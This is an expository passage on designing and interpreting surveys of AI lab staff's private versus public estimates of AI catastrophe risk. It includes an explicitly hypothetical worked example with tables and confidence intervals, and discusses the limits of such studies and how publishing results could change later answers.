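If staff predict that 20% of their colleagues accept the statement, when 35% do, believers in that lab may be keeping quiet. But people also misjudge each other on subjects that nobody hides. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), about 125 alignment researchers overestimated how much their community values intelligence compared with skills such as collaboration.

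Staff's predictions of their colleagues' worry might also be too high if they have read many remarks about how worried others in the industry are. For example, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir copied, the Google engineer Jon Wolverton wrote that most industry leaders see "an uncomfortably high probability that things could go terribly wrong".

The Mars forecast is a control here too. If staff misjudge their colleagues' views on Mars as much as on AI risk, the error is no evidence of concealment. The people who answered the survey may also differ from the rest of the lab, in which case staff predictions could describe the lab better than the survey does.

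### An invented result for lab staff

Suppose 1,040 of the 13,000 people invited to the lab study take part, and 520 get each form. Twenty quit the anonymous form and 40 quit the attributed one.

| | Anonymous | Attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the form | 500 | 480 |
| Put the chance at 10% or more | 175 (35%) | 120 (25%) |
| Put it at 50% or more | 30 (6%) | 24 (5%) |
| Accepted the false statement | 15 (3%) | 5 (1%) |

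The gap is 10 points with a standard error of 2.9, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16.

Someone who ticks at random accepts the false statement half the time, so about 6% of the anonymous group and 2% of the attributed group answered carelessly. Removing their answers narrows the gap between the groups to 9.5 points. The attributed form also had 20 more people quit than the anonymous one. If all 20 held the belief, the attributed group's share would be 28% and the gap would be 7 points, with an interval from about 1 to 13.

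Among the anonymous respondents, 36% of those who expected press coverage put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 34% of the others. That gap does not suggest exaggeration, but with 250 people in each half, the study could have missed an effect of several points. Most of the difference between the forms comes from answers between 10% and 50%, and people trying to cause alarm would probably have chosen the top band.

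The registered split shows that the two groups moved in opposite directions:

| | Anonymous | Attributed | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 65 of 100 (65%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | −10 | −23 to +3 |
| Everyone else | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 48 of 384 (12.5%) | +15 | +9 to +21 |

Staff outside the safety teams reported much less worry under their own names. Safety staff may have reported more, but that difference could be due to chance.

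On average, staff predicted that 22% of the anonymous group would put the chance at 10% or more, which is 13 points too low. They also underestimated support for the Mars forecast by 12 points, so the predictions add no evidence that anyone is hiding worry.

A careful author could publish this sentence:

*Among staff at three AI companies who had agreed that we might publish their names, 35% of those who answered anonymously and 25% of those who answered by name put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at 10% or more (a difference of 10 points, 95% interval 4 to 16).*

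The sentence after the result should give the 8% response rate and define "catastrophe". The headline "One in three AI insiders secretly expects AI to kill millions" would overstate the result. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe doesn't expect one. A quarter of the staff were willing to give that estimate under their own names, so "secretly" could apply to only about one in ten. The study also has no answers from the 92% of invited staff who didn't take part.

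### What no result can show

If lab staff's private estimates of AI risk are higher than their public ones, outsiders have been misinformed about what staff think and may reasonably give more weight to the private estimates. But hiding a belief doesn't make it more likely to be true, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether an estimate of, say, 10% is too high or too low.

None of these methods can identify people who have convinced themselves of a view, because those people give the same answer whoever is listening. Interviews after someone has left a job come closest, since leaving may remove their motive for holding the view as well as the pressure to express it. But a former engineer who now sees more danger may have changed their mind because of new evidence, and may misremember what they believed while in the job.

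The results also can't show what a particular person thinks. In the invented study, 75% of the attributed group put the chance below 10%, compared with 65% of the anonymous group. If nobody misreported in the other direction, about 13% of those who gave a low figure by name would have said 10% or more anonymously. A journalist who assumed any named engineer with a low estimate was hiding a higher one would be wrong about 87% of the time.

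### How publishing a gap could change later answers

People who learn that 35% of their colleagues share a belief they thought was rare may start to admit it. Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* hoped for a similar effect. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that once people at the various labs see that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible". Publishing the gap could also make people more guarded, if managers respond by asking who talked to the researchers. Sceptics might hide their views if they concluded they were outnumbered.

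Researchers can measure this effect before releasing the results by recruiting another 1,000 lab staff, telling a random half what the study found, and asking everyone for an estimate under their own name. This would be enough to detect a change of about 8 points. If the study covers several labs, the researchers should finish collecting answers at all of them before publishing anything about one.

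After a survey's results are published, repeating it is no longer a clean test of those results. If the gap between anonymous and attributed answers fell from 10 points to 3, the original result might have been a fluke, or the report might have made people more willing to speak openly.
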